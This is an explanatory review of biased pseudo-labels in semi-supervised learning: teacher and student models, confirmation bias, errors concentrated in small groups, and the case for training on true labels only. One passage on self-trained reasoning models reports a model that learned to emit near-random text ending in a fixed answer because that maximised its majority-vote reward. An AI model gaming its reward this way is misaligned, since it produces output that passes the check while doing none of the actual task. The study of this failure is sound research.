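# Biased pseudo-labels in semi-supervised learning and the losses meant to correct them

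## Teachers, students and pseudo-labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of examples that people have labelled and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. A label is the answer the model should give for an input, such as the transcript of a recording or the age of the person in a photograph. In many semi-supervised methods, one model, the teacher, predicts a label for each unlabelled input, and another model, the student, trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

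The student's results then depend on the teacher's mistakes, especially on whether they are systematic. A speech recogniser that makes random errors does limited harm, but one that mistranscribes a particular accent the same way every time does more, because additional recordings of that accent only give the student more copies of the mistake. Researchers have proposed several loss functions meant to correct for such errors, but they disagree about when the correction is worthwhile.

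### Why labels are scarce, and why unlabelled data might help

Recordings, scans and photographs accumulate as a by-product of other work, but labelling them takes a person's time. Outlining an organ or a lesion in a medical scan takes a specialist, and *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) gives this as the reason pseudo-labels are popular in that field. For language models, the label is often a person's judgement about which of two answers is better. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and that annotators often disagree. Unlabelled examples can far outnumber labelled ones. In an experiment on Californian house prices in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025), the student received about 100 labelled examples and about 18,000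 unlabelled ones.

The classical argument that a model can learn from unlabelled inputs assumes that inputs in the same dense cluster probably share a label. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, call this assumption smoothness. Unlabelled examples show where the clusters are, and if the assumption holds, the boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions between them. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, object that assumptions of this kind are strong and essentially untestable.

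A teacher may have learned from data the student never had, and it can also smooth out noise in the original labels. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, cite an early example from the 1990s, the "born-again tree" of Breiman and Shang, in which a single decision tree learned to imitate the combined output of many trees. If the teacher is accurate, a student trained on its outputs can outperform one trained on the original data.

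### A fixed teacher, or a model that labels for itself

In the simpler arrangement, the teacher labels the unlabelled data and does not change while the student trains. *StreamHear* (2026) describes an example from speech recognition. The teacher processes each recording whole, so it can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning. It trains on the labelled recordings and then transcribes the unlabelled ones once. A separate student, built to transcribe speech as it arrives, trains on both the human and machine transcripts. The teacher does not have to be trained on the student's labelled data. In language-model training, for example, it may be an existing model that judges which of two answers is better.

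In self-training, a model labels some of its own training data. Schmutz and colleagues trace the idea to a pattern-recognition machine that Scudder described in 1965. Amini and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a classifier trained on the labelled examples. The classifier predicts labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the algorithm moves the most confident predictions into the training set. A new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no unlabelled inputs remain or none passes the confidence threshold. If the first classifier labelled everything at once, retraining would only produce a classifier that performs the same as the first, so the selection matters. But a high threshold relies heavily on the model's own confidence, and a model that has seen few labels can be confidently wrong. When it then trains on its wrong predictions, it becomes more certain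 of them. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) and other papers call this problem confirmation bias.

Both arrangements are in current use, and some systems fall between them. In the audiovisual speech recogniser of *Pay Attention to CTC* (2026), the teacher is a running average of the student's past parameters. After each training step, the teacher's new parameters are $\tau$ times its old ones plus $1-\tau$ times the student's. Because $\tau$ rises from 0.998 to 1 during training, the teacher follows the student slowly and has almost stopped changing by the end. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) instead adjusts the teacher according to how well its student does on labelled data.

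The term "self-training" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) and *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) use it for a teacher that labels the data for a separately trained student. Shoham and colleagues reserve it for a model that produces its own pseudo-labels and keeps updating them, which is the clearer usage. Their own work uses a fixed teacher, because constant pseudo-labels make training more stable and the bias easier to analyse.

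### The loss, and two ways to fill it in

Training needs a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. That number is the loss, $\ell_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label and $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. When the task is to guess an age, the loss might be the squared difference between the guess and the true age. A developer cares less about the loss on any one example than about its expected value over the whole population $P$ from which examples come. This expected loss is the risk:

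$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody has the whole population. The usual substitute is the empirical risk, the average loss over a sample. With $n$ labelled examples, the obvious choice is to average over those and throw the unlabelled data away. This is the labelled-only loss:

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{\ell_\theta(x_1, y_1) + \ell_\theta(x_2, y_2) + \dots + \ell_\theta(x_n, y_n)}{n}.$$

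Now add $N$ unlabelled inputs and a teacher $f$, so that $f(x)$ is the pseudo-label for input $x$. The ordinary pseudo-label loss pools everything and treats each pseudo-label as true:

$$L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n+N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \ell_\theta(x_i, f(x_i))\right).$$

Every example counts equally in this formula, so the true labels get $n/(n+N)$ of the total weight. With the house-price figures above, 100 labelled examples and 18,000 unlabelled ones, that is about half of one percent, so the student learns almost entirely from the teacher. Shoham and colleagues write the ordinary loss in another common form, adding the average loss on the labelled set to the average loss on the unlabelled set, which gives the two sets equal weight whatever their sizes. Amini and colleagues put an adjustable factor on the pseudo-labelled part. The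 choice changes how much the teacher's errors affect the student, but all of these weightings treat wrong pseudo-labels the same as right ones.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose a developer wants to know the average age in a population, $\theta^*$, and estimates it from a sample. A fresh sample would give a slightly different estimate $\hat\theta$, and many fresh samples would give a whole spread of them. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The bias is the distance from that average to the truth, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta^*$. The mean squared error combines the two:

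$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta).$$

Averaging over more examples reduces random error because overshoots and undershoots cancel, but it does not reduce an error that is always in the same direction.

A hypothetical example shows when biased pseudo-labels can still be useful. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the developer has 100 true ages. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the mean age with a variance of $400/100 = 4$, so its mean squared error is 4. Now suppose a teacher guesses the ages in 18,000 other photographs, with the same spread but one year too high on average. The average guess has a variance of only about 0.02 and a squared bias of 1, so its mean squared error is about 1.02, well below that of the 100 true ages. If the teacher guesses three years too high on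 average, the mean squared error rises to about 9.02, and the true ages give the better estimate. The break-even point is a bias of about two years. With 1,000 true ages, it drops to about 0.6 years, so a teacher that was accurate enough when labels were scarce can make the estimate worse once there are more of them.

A loss is likewise an unbiased estimate of the risk if, for any fixed $\theta$, its expected value equals $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The labelled-only loss is unbiased when the labelled examples are a fair sample of the population. Frankel and colleagues note that the ordinary pseudo-label loss is generally biased unless the pseudo-labels are perfect.

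Teacher bias is the part of the teacher's error that does not average out. For example, language models that judge other models' answers often favour long answers and flattering ones. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) derives an error bound for choosing between models using pseudo-labels, in which even a moderate bias in the labelling model can outweigh the variance once data are plentiful. Averaging over the whole population can also hide bias. A teacher that overestimates young people's ages by five years and underestimates old people's by the same amount has no bias on average if the two groups are equally large, yet it is wrong about both. Teacher bias can therefore also be defined within a group, meaning a part of the population, such as a class, an age band or an accent, on which the teacher's accuracy may differ.

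### Two shifts that are easy to confuse

The term "distribution shift", common in papers on biased teachers, covers two situations with different consequences. For example, a student model may have to transcribe both Scottish and American speech.

The shift can lie between the teacher's training data and the student's data. Suppose a company trained the teacher almost wholly on American recordings, while the student's labelled and unlabelled recordings are each half Scottish. The teacher makes more mistakes on Scottish speech, and might get 30 percent of words wrong there against 5 percent for American speech. Running the teacher on the student's labelled recordings and comparing its output with the true transcripts would then show an average error of 17.5 percent. We can expect the same average on the unlabelled recordings.

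In the other situation, the student's labelled and unlabelled data differ. Suppose nine in ten of the labelled recordings are American but only half of the unlabelled ones are. The same check now gives an average error of 7.5 percent, while the true figure on the unlabelled recordings is still 17.5 percent. The check therefore understates the teacher's error on the recordings where its labels are used. A difference in the groups' shares, as in this example, is called group-mix mismatch.

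Shoham and colleagues deliberately create the teacher–student kind of shift in their experiments. To guess ages from faces, they trained the teacher on about 800 people over 30 and anywhere from 10 to about 800 people under 30, but drew the student's labelled and unlabelled faces from a common pool. Their results therefore bear on teachers trained on skewed data. They name a shift between labelled and unlabelled data as a key limitation of their method, because the corrected loss uses the teacher's errors on labelled examples to cancel its expected error on unlabelled ones, and this requires the labelled examples to be representative. Zhu and colleagues treat this second shift separately and give it a different loss.

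The two shifts can also occur together. In basic self-training, the teacher learns only from the student's own labelled examples, so if the teacher was trained on the wrong mix of groups, the labelled set has the wrong mix too. Yamamoto and Wainwright study a setting of this type. Their teacher learns from labelled "source" data, and the student has to perform well on "target" inputs, which may follow a different distribution and have no true labels.

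### Which examples get labels

Whether labelled and unlabelled data match depends on how examples came to have labels. The usual assumption is that labels are missing completely at random: whether an example has a label is independent of both its input and the label itself. Write $r = 1$ for an example with a label and $r = 0$ for one without. Schmutz and colleagues state the assumption as

$$p(x, y, r) = p(x, y)\,p(r).$$

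In effect, each example is chosen for labelling independently and with the same probability, which is probably not one half. The labelled set is then a random sample of the whole, so the labelled and unlabelled data differ only by chance. This assumption doesn't restrict the teacher, which may have been trained on any data.

There are two weaker assumptions. Labels are "missing at random" if the chance that an example is labelled depends on the input but, given the input, not on the label itself. This can hold when a rule sends only certain kinds of scan to a radiologist. Labels are "missing not at random" if the chance also depends on the label, as when a clinic records diagnoses more diligently for one disease than for another.

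Schmutz and colleagues observe that most semi-supervised work assumes, without saying so, that labels are missing completely at random. This is true of standard benchmarks, which start from fully labelled image collections and hide labels at random. Outside the benchmarks, the assumption often fails. Annotators skip ambiguous cases or label some classes more than others, according to Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (2026) gives the example of triage rules that decide which medical images receive an expensive label. Training only on the labelled data doesn't avoid the problem, because its loss is also a biased estimate of the risk in these cases.

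Statisticians differ on how to handle this. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) keeps the strict assumption because the weaker one is hard to verify when most labels are missing. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (2025) adopts "missing at random" to allow for selection in the labelled data. Wu and colleagues treat the missing labels as evidence. If annotators skip ambiguous cases, a missing label suggests that the example lies near the boundary between classes. A classifier that uses this rule can even have a smaller expected error than one trained on a complete set of labels, but only if it models the rule correctly.

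### Four responses

Researchers have responded to teacher bias in four ways. The first is to train only on the true labels, which avoids the teacher's errors but gives up the unlabelled data. The second keeps the ordinary pseudo-label loss and tries to improve the pseudo-labels, for instance by filtering out doubtful ones or combining several teachers. The third, the corrected loss, leaves the pseudo-labels unchanged and cancels the teacher's expected error in the formula. The fourth, proposed by Frankel and colleagues, deliberately leaves some bias in exchange for lower variance, a trade-off like the one in the age example. The four can be compared on how they treat groups the teacher labels poorly, how they perform when the labelled and unlabelled data differ, and whether correcting the loss improves results enough in practice to justify the extra work.

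## How a teacher's error reaches the student, and the case for using true labels only

Labelled-only training is worth its cost only if pseudo-labels can do real damage. Estimating a single average is enough to show that they can.

### The error in an estimated mean

Suppose the student consists of one number, $\theta$, its guess at the average label in the population, and the loss is the squared difference $(\theta - y)^2$. The number with the smallest average squared difference from a list is the list's own average. Labelled-only training therefore returns the average of the $n$ true labels. The ordinary pseudo-label loss returns the average of all $n+N$ labels:

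$$\hat\theta_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{n+N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f(x_i)\right).$$

Write $b = \mathbb{E}[f(X) - Y]$ for the teacher's mean error. The true labels add no bias and each of the $N$ pseudo-labels adds $b$, so the estimate has a bias of

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{pseudo}}] - \theta^* = \frac{N}{n+N}\,b.$$

If the teacher learned from separate data, the mean squared error is

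$$\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2 b^2 + \frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) + N\,\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}{(n+N)^2},$$

compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for labelled-only training. More unlabelled data shrinks the variance term towards zero, but it also moves the fraction $N/(n+N)$ towards 1, so the bias grows until it equals the teacher's. Collecting true labels in proportion doesn't help either. At a hundred unlabelled examples for each labelled one, the fraction stays at 0.99 however large both sets become. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that contains the same squared-bias term, doubled. They add that two common variants of the loss, one with extra weight on the true labels and one with a confidence threshold for pseudo-labels, have the same problem.

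With a squared loss and plenty of data, a sufficiently flexible student inherits part of the teacher's error at each input. Its prediction at $x$ approaches a weighted average of the true expected label and the teacher's pseudo-label, with weights $n/(n+N)$ and $N/(n+N)$. A simpler student may smooth over some of the teacher's mistakes because it cannot reproduce them, but an error that covers a whole region or group will usually remain.

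### Two groups and one teacher

Suppose a population is 80 percent group A and 20 percent group B, and the true labels have the same mean in both groups. The labels have a variance of 25, overall and within each group, of which 21 is predictable from the input and 4 is noise. The teacher captures all the predictable variation, and its guesses are right on average in group A but 5 too low in group B. The developer has 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, with the two groups in the same proportions as in the population.

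The teacher's mean error is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -1$. Labelled-only training has a squared error of $25/100 = 0.25$. The ordinary loss has almost no variance, but its bias of $-0.99$ adds 0.98 to its squared error, making that error about four times as large. The table shows how the ordinary loss's squared error changes as unlabelled data is added to the same 100 true labels.

| Unlabelled examples, $N$ | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
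|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 14 | 0.015 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| 33 | 0.062 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.826 | 0.023 | 0.849 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.0025 | 0.983 |

A few pseudo-labels help slightly, and the best number to add is about 14. Adding more than 33 makes the estimate worse than using the true labels alone. Giving the labelled and unlabelled sets equal weight would halve the bias, but the squared error with 10,000 unlabelled examples would still be 0.31.

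As in the earlier age example, using only true labels gives the larger error when those labels are scarce. The labelled-only error is $25/n$, while the ordinary error stays close to 1 because the teacher's bias dominates it, so the two are equal near $n = 25$. With ten labels, the labelled-only error is 2.5 and the ordinary error is about 1.0, so a developer should use the teacher, at least to estimate the overall mean.

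The group means look very different:

| Squared error of the estimated mean | Labelled-only | Ordinary pseudo-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Group A (80 true labels, 8,000 pseudo-labels) | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Group B (20 true labels, 2,000 pseudo-labels) | 1.25 | 24.5 |

Group A's error falls by a factor of more than 100, while group B's rises about twentyfold. Estimating group B's mean from one true label drawn at random would give a squared error of 25, so the 2,000 pseudo-labels are about as useful for this purpose as one true label.

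The problem is visible in the overall error in this example, but it can be hidden when group B is smaller. If group B made up only 5 percent of the population and everything else stayed the same, the teacher's mean error would be only a quarter of a unit, and the ordinary loss would have an overall squared error of 0.06, well below the 0.25 of labelled-only training. A developer who checked only the overall error would adopt the pseudo-labels, and group B's error would rise from 5 to 24.5.

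Errors in opposite directions can cancel and hide the damage, as in the earlier example of young and old people's ages. If group B's share is again 20 percent and the teacher guesses 1.25 too high in group A, the overall squared error is only 0.003. But both groups have larger errors than with labelled-only training, at 1.5 for group A and still 24.5 for group B. Scoring individual predictions prevents this cancellation, though a small group still counts only in proportion to its share. Schmutz and colleagues cite measurements of such uneven effects in real classifiers.

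### When the model is its own teacher

One might hope that a self-training model would correct itself, since it sees the true labels again in every round. For a model that predicts the same constant for every input, it does, but very slowly. Let $\theta_k$ be the constant after round $k$ and $\bar y$ the average of the true labels. The model labels all $N$ unlabelled examples with $\theta_k$ and refits to everything, which gives

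$$\theta_{k+1} = \frac{n\bar y + N\theta_k}{n+N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_{k+1} - \bar y = \frac{N}{n+N}\,(\theta_k - \bar y).$$

With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, each round removes about 1 percent of the remaining gap, so halving it takes about 70 rounds. A model that starts 5 too low is still 4.5 too low after ten rounds. It eventually converges to $\bar y$, the labelled-only estimate, which the developer could have computed at the start.

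Hard class labels can prevent even this slow recovery. Suppose that ten labelled and 1,000 unlabelled photographs, all of cats, look alike to a model, and that early in training it gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that refitting sets this probability to the average label in the cluster. If the model's probabilities are used as soft pseudo-labels, the probability of "dog" falls by about 1 percent a round and is below one half after 19 rounds. If only the most likely class is used, all 1,000 unlabelled photographs are labelled "dog". Refitting then raises the probability to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99, and it stays there because every later round assigns the same labels. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have blocked the first step, but not if the model had started at 0.96.

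Arazo and colleagues measured this effect in 2019, calling it confirmation bias and defining it as overfitting to a network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. They trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and hid all but 500 or 4,000 of the labels. They used soft pseudo-labels, updated after each pass through the data, but their loss also included a term that pushed each prediction towards a single class, which has some of the effect of rounding. To track the bias, they took the images that the network currently got wrong and measured how far its predictions for them were from an even spread over the classes. In the basic version, the network became much more certain of its wrong answers as training went on.

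This basic version had a validation error of 11.4 percent with 4,000 labels and 52.4 percent with 500. Networks trained only on the true labels had test errors of 19.3 and 43.6 percent, respectively. The comparison is rough because the labelled-only networks had extra data augmentation and dropout, but it suggests that pseudo-labels helped when true labels were fairly plentiful and hurt when they were scarce.

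That is the opposite of the two-group example, where scarce labels favoured the teacher. The teacher there came from outside, and its quality did not depend on $n$. A self-training model learns from the same few labels, so its pseudo-labels get worse when there are fewer of them.

Arazo and colleagues also tested how much the balance between true labels and pseudo-labels matters. With 500 labels, a training batch of 100 images contained about one true label. When they put at least 16 true labels in each batch and changed nothing else, the error fell from 52.4 to 35.1 percent.

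Language models that train without true answers show a more extreme version of this problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each mathematics problem 32 times and used the most common answer as the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts that agreed with it. Accuracy on competition problems outside the training set roughly doubled, and early in training it rose about as fast as with true answers. On the hardest of three training sets, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun producing near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward, because when all 32 answers are identical, each one matches the majority.

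*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong label reinforces itself. When the most popular answer is wrong, training rewards the attempts that repeat it and gives correct attempts nothing. The wrong answer then becomes more likely in the next sample, which increases its lead. The majority is wrong much more often on harder questions, which may be why training on the hardest set failed first. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in this kind of training.

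Shafayat and colleagues then generated pseudo-labels with the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with updated labels. A fixed teacher keeps its original errors, but they cannot grow. Stopping early also avoided the collapse, though choosing when to stop required a small validation set with true answers.

Stronger starting models have not removed the problem. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) reports that image segmentation performance still peaks early and then declines when the teacher builds on a large pre-trained model and the rule for accepting pseudo-labels is too permissive. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the data also change between training sessions, the model's initial biases carry over from one session to the next.

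### The argument for true labels only

Training only on labelled data avoids these problems. Its loss is unbiased if labels are missing completely at random, so, as Schmutz and colleagues point out, the standard results of learning theory apply to it unchanged. The developer doesn't need to know how accurate a teacher is or how the inputs cluster.

Pseudo-labelling relies on assumptions about the data, usually the smoothness assumption. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) reviews what theory can establish without such assumptions, and the results are mostly discouraging. If the set of possible inputs is finite and any assignment of labels to them is allowed, unlabelled data give essentially no advantage, because the missing labels could be anything. For a broad family of classifiers, there is also always some labelling of the unlabelled data on which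 the semi-supervised version does worse than the supervised one.

Testing the assumption first would require labels, and Mey and Loog conjecture that it would probably take as many as learning a good classifier directly. They also describe cases where relying on the assumption greatly reduces the number of labels needed. For example, if two classes lie on two concentric spheres in a space of many dimensions, a learner with enough unlabelled data can find the spheres and then needs only one label per class. A supervised learner needs more labels as the number of dimensions rises.

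Schmutz and colleagues built a small example in which pseudo-labels made a network's probability estimates worse. They drew points on a line from two slightly overlapping uniform distributions, one per class. They gave a four-layer network 25,000 labelled and 25,000 unlabelled points and accepted pseudo-labels with a confidence above 0.70. Trained on the labelled points alone, the network learned the true probability of each class at every point. With pseudo-labels, it underestimated the probability of one class between 1 and 3.

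To see why, suppose one in four points in the overlap belongs to class 1. A network that has learned this correctly is 75 percent confident in class 0, so it labels every unlabelled point there as class 0. With equal numbers of true labels and pseudo-labels, the apparent share of class 1 drops from 25 to 12.5 percent. Training on this mix makes the network more confident in class 0, so the pseudo-labels don't change. Each pseudo-label was the best available guess for its point, and the network still chooses the same class, so its accuracy does not fall. But its probabilities are wrong, which matters to anyone who uses them to decide, for example, when to call in a doctor. Pseudo-labels are unnecessary for a one-dimensional problem with 25,000 labels, but having that many labels also means that a shortage of them cannot explain the failure.

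Machine learning often tolerates bias in the loss, including bias from regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values. Schmutz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-labels from regularisation because a regulariser's influence fades as data accumulate, while developers usually keep the weight on pseudo-labels constant. Regularisation also tends to make a model's predictions smoother, whereas pseudo-labels make them sharper. Schmutz and colleagues concede that training on a biased loss is not necessarily unsafe, but maintain that guarantees for it are hard to obtain.

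Large pre-trained models have strengthened the practical case for labelled-only training. Zhang and colleagues adapted two such image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to six tasks with few labels, using two techniques that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters. With DINOv2, labelled-only training averaged 56.0 percent accuracy with one technique and 51.6 percent with the other, and all four established semi-supervised methods they tested scored lower in both cases. With CLIP the results were closer, and the best semi-supervised method beat labelled-only training by 4.0 points with one technique and 0.7 with the other. Plain self-training on a single model's pseudo-labels raised the average in two of the four combinations of model and technique and lowered it in the other two. Labelled-only training may compete this well because pre-training on millions of images has already taught these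 models much of what they would otherwise learn from unlabelled data. But the unlabelled images were still useful, since combining the pseudo-labels of several models beat labelled-only training on average in all four combinations.

Even accurate pseudo-labels may add little. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) reports only limited gains over supervised baselines with a confidence threshold of 0.95, and attributes this mainly to which images the threshold selects. A model has least to learn from images it is already confident about. True labels can instead be collected for examples the model gets wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* used a limited labelling budget to obtain true labels for the examples with the most harmful pseudo-labels. Training on these true labels alone, with no pseudo-labels, still produced strong gains.

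### What counts as "safe"

Because unlabelled data can make a model worse, some researchers look for "safe" semi-supervised methods, which never perform worse than training on the labelled data alone. The guarantees vary widely. Mey and Loog describe a method by Li and Zhou that generates several ways of dividing the unlabelled data into classes and picks the one with the largest worst-case gain over the supervised classifier. If the correct division is among them, the method is never less accurate than the supervised classifier on the unlabelled data. A method by Loog needs no such assumption, but its guarantee covers the likelihood, which measures how well a probability model fits the data, and accuracy could still fall. Some of the guarantees that Schmutz and colleagues list cover only the loss on the training data.

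Schmutz and colleagues call a method safe if its theoretical guarantees are at least similar to those of labelled-only training. They insist on theory because a developer with few labels can't reliably test whether the unlabelled data helped. A method can meet this standard and still perform worse than labelled-only training on a particular dataset.

The standard also means little unless labels are missing completely at random, because otherwise labelled-only training is biased too. A guarantee about the overall risk also does not protect each group. When group B is 5 percent of the population in the example, pseudo-labels improve the overall estimate but make group B's estimate nearly five times worse.

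### The price in variance

The squared error of labelled-only training is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many labels. If the teacher in the two-group example were right on average in both groups, the ordinary loss would have a squared error of about 0.002. Labelled-only training would need about 12,000 true labels to match that, but the developer has 100.

Using only true labels hurts small groups most. Group B has just 20 true labels, so its labelled-only error is four times group A's, even though its labels are no noisier. Pseudo-labels from a biased teacher would therefore improve the estimate for group B as long as the teacher's bias there stayed below about 1.1. The limit for group A is about 0.6.

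The bias in group B is 5, far beyond that limit, but the teacher's guesses there are still informative. They are too low by a constant amount and otherwise follow all the predictable variation in the labels. Comparing them with the 20 true labels, which labelled-only training does not do, would reveal the offset to within about half a unit.

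## Improving the pseudo-labels and keeping the ordinary loss

Many semi-supervised learning methods keep the ordinary pseudo-label loss and try to train on fewer wrong labels. If the pseudo-labels are accurate enough, the reduction in variance outweighs the remaining bias.

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from Arazo and colleagues. With 500 labels, their basic version did worse than labelled-only training. The repairs described below cut its error on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for labelled-only training with the same data augmentation and dropout. *Meta Pseudo Labels* later reached 96.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, while a network of the same design trained on all 50,000 true labels reached 94.9 percent.

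### Thresholds, soft labels and mixup

The simplest repair is to discard doubtful pseudo-labels. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, first classifies a lightly altered (for example, mirrored) copy of each unlabelled image. If the most likely class has a probability above a threshold such as 0.95, FixMatch trains the model to predict that class for a heavily distorted copy. Otherwise it ignores the image in that step. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) points out that FixMatch divides the total loss by the number of unlabelled images in the batch, not by the number it accepts. Pseudo-labels therefore carry little weight early in training, when few pass the threshold. Two successors, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, adjust the threshold as training proceeds.

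A confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *MTSSL* (2026) shows that, for a simple logistic model, raising the threshold removes both correct and wrong pseudo-labels, and notes that some wrong ones always pass. *CoVar* (2026) adds that a poorly calibrated model can be as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical case for thresholds heuristic and derives a formula for the bias that any threshold causes when the pseudo-labels are used in a later regression.

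*CW-BASS v2* measured how reliable confident pseudo-labels are in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. On Pascal VOC images, a teacher built on DINOv2 had a confidence of at least 0.95 for 98 percent of pixels and was usually right about them. A fixed threshold of 0.95 scored 87.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions, while an adaptive threshold that accepted more pixels scored 82.3. On another dataset, ADE20K, only 89.3 percent of the confident pixels were correct, and the adaptive threshold did slightly better in a single run. The same check on ADE20K training images gave 98.4 percent, so a developer who estimated the teacher's reliability from its training data would have missed most of the errors.

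Filtering can also lower the overall error rate without helping the group where it is highest. Suppose a teacher labels 8,000 images from group A, with 10 percent errors, and 2,000 from group B, with 30 percent errors. Suppose also that a confidence threshold removes 10 percent of the correct labels in both groups. In group A, the teacher has low confidence in most of its wrong labels, so the threshold removes 90 percent of them. In group B, it is as confident when wrong as when right, so the threshold removes only 10 percent of the wrong labels. The overall error rate falls from 14 percent to about 7 percent, but group B's stays at 30 percent.

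| | Error rate before filtering | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 1.2% |
| Group B | 30% | 30% |
| All pseudo-labels | 14% | 7.4% |

The overall error rate nearly halves, but group B's does not change.

Arazo and colleagues kept uncertain predictions as soft labels instead of discarding them, and found that soft labels worked better than rounding to the most likely class. They combined soft labels with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. For a random $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the input is $\delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q$ and the label is the same blend of the two labels. Most blended labels are uncertain, so training on them makes the network less likely to become very confident in any one pseudo-label.

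With 500 labels, mixup alone reduced the validation error from 52.4 to 32.1 percent. Combining it with the minimum of 16 true labels per batch reduced the error to 13.7 percent, a much larger improvement than either change made alone. Dropout and extra colour distortion reduced it further, to 9.2 percent.

These gains depended on the settings. In a different network, mixup and the minimum number of true labels left an error of 29.5 percent. A little dropout reduced this to 14.1, but more dropout raised it to 30.6. Arazo and colleagues could see such differences because they had 5,000 labelled validation images, ten times the number of labelled images used for training. A developer with only 500 labels in total would find it much harder to choose the right settings. The loss Arazo and colleagues used also pushed the average prediction towards equal class shares, which is correct for CIFAR-10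 but not for most data collected outside a benchmark.

### Adjusting the teacher to help the student

*Meta Pseudo Labels* relies on the student's performance on true labels instead of the model's own confidence. Write $\theta_T$ for the teacher's parameters and $L_u$ for the student's loss on a batch of pseudo-labelled examples. The student takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_u(\theta, \theta_T).$$

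The algorithm then computes the updated student's loss on a batch of examples with true labels, $L_n(\theta')$, and changes $\theta_T$ in the direction that would have made this loss smaller. If training on boats that the teacher labelled "planes" made the student worse at recognising the boats in this batch, the teacher becomes less likely to give them that label. Training a student to completion for every change to the teacher would be ideal but would take far too much computation, so the algorithm considers the effect of only one student update.

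This method reached 90.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, using ImageNet as the labelled data and about 300 million other images as the unlabelled data. In a smaller test with labels for a tenth of ImageNet, it scored 73.9 percent, compared with 68.1 for the semi-supervised method that also helped train its teacher. The idea does not improve every newer method. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this kind of correction on a learner that already had adaptive thresholds. On its own, the correction brought no improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy, but it helped when combined with a score for choosing which examples to use.

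The feedback is also an average over the labelled examples. If a group makes up only 5 percent of them, a change to the teacher that harms that group can still improve the average by helping on the other examples. If a group has no labelled examples, the feedback provides no direct evidence of the teacher's errors on it.

### Separate heads for making and using pseudo-labels

*Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmation bias affects classes very unevenly. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent on some classes and lowered it from 15 percent to zero on others.

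One method divides the network into a shared part that extracts features and two small classifiers, or heads. The main head makes the pseudo-labels but trains only on true labels. The second head trains on the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. Wrong pseudo-labels can still distort the shared features, but they no longer change the main head directly.

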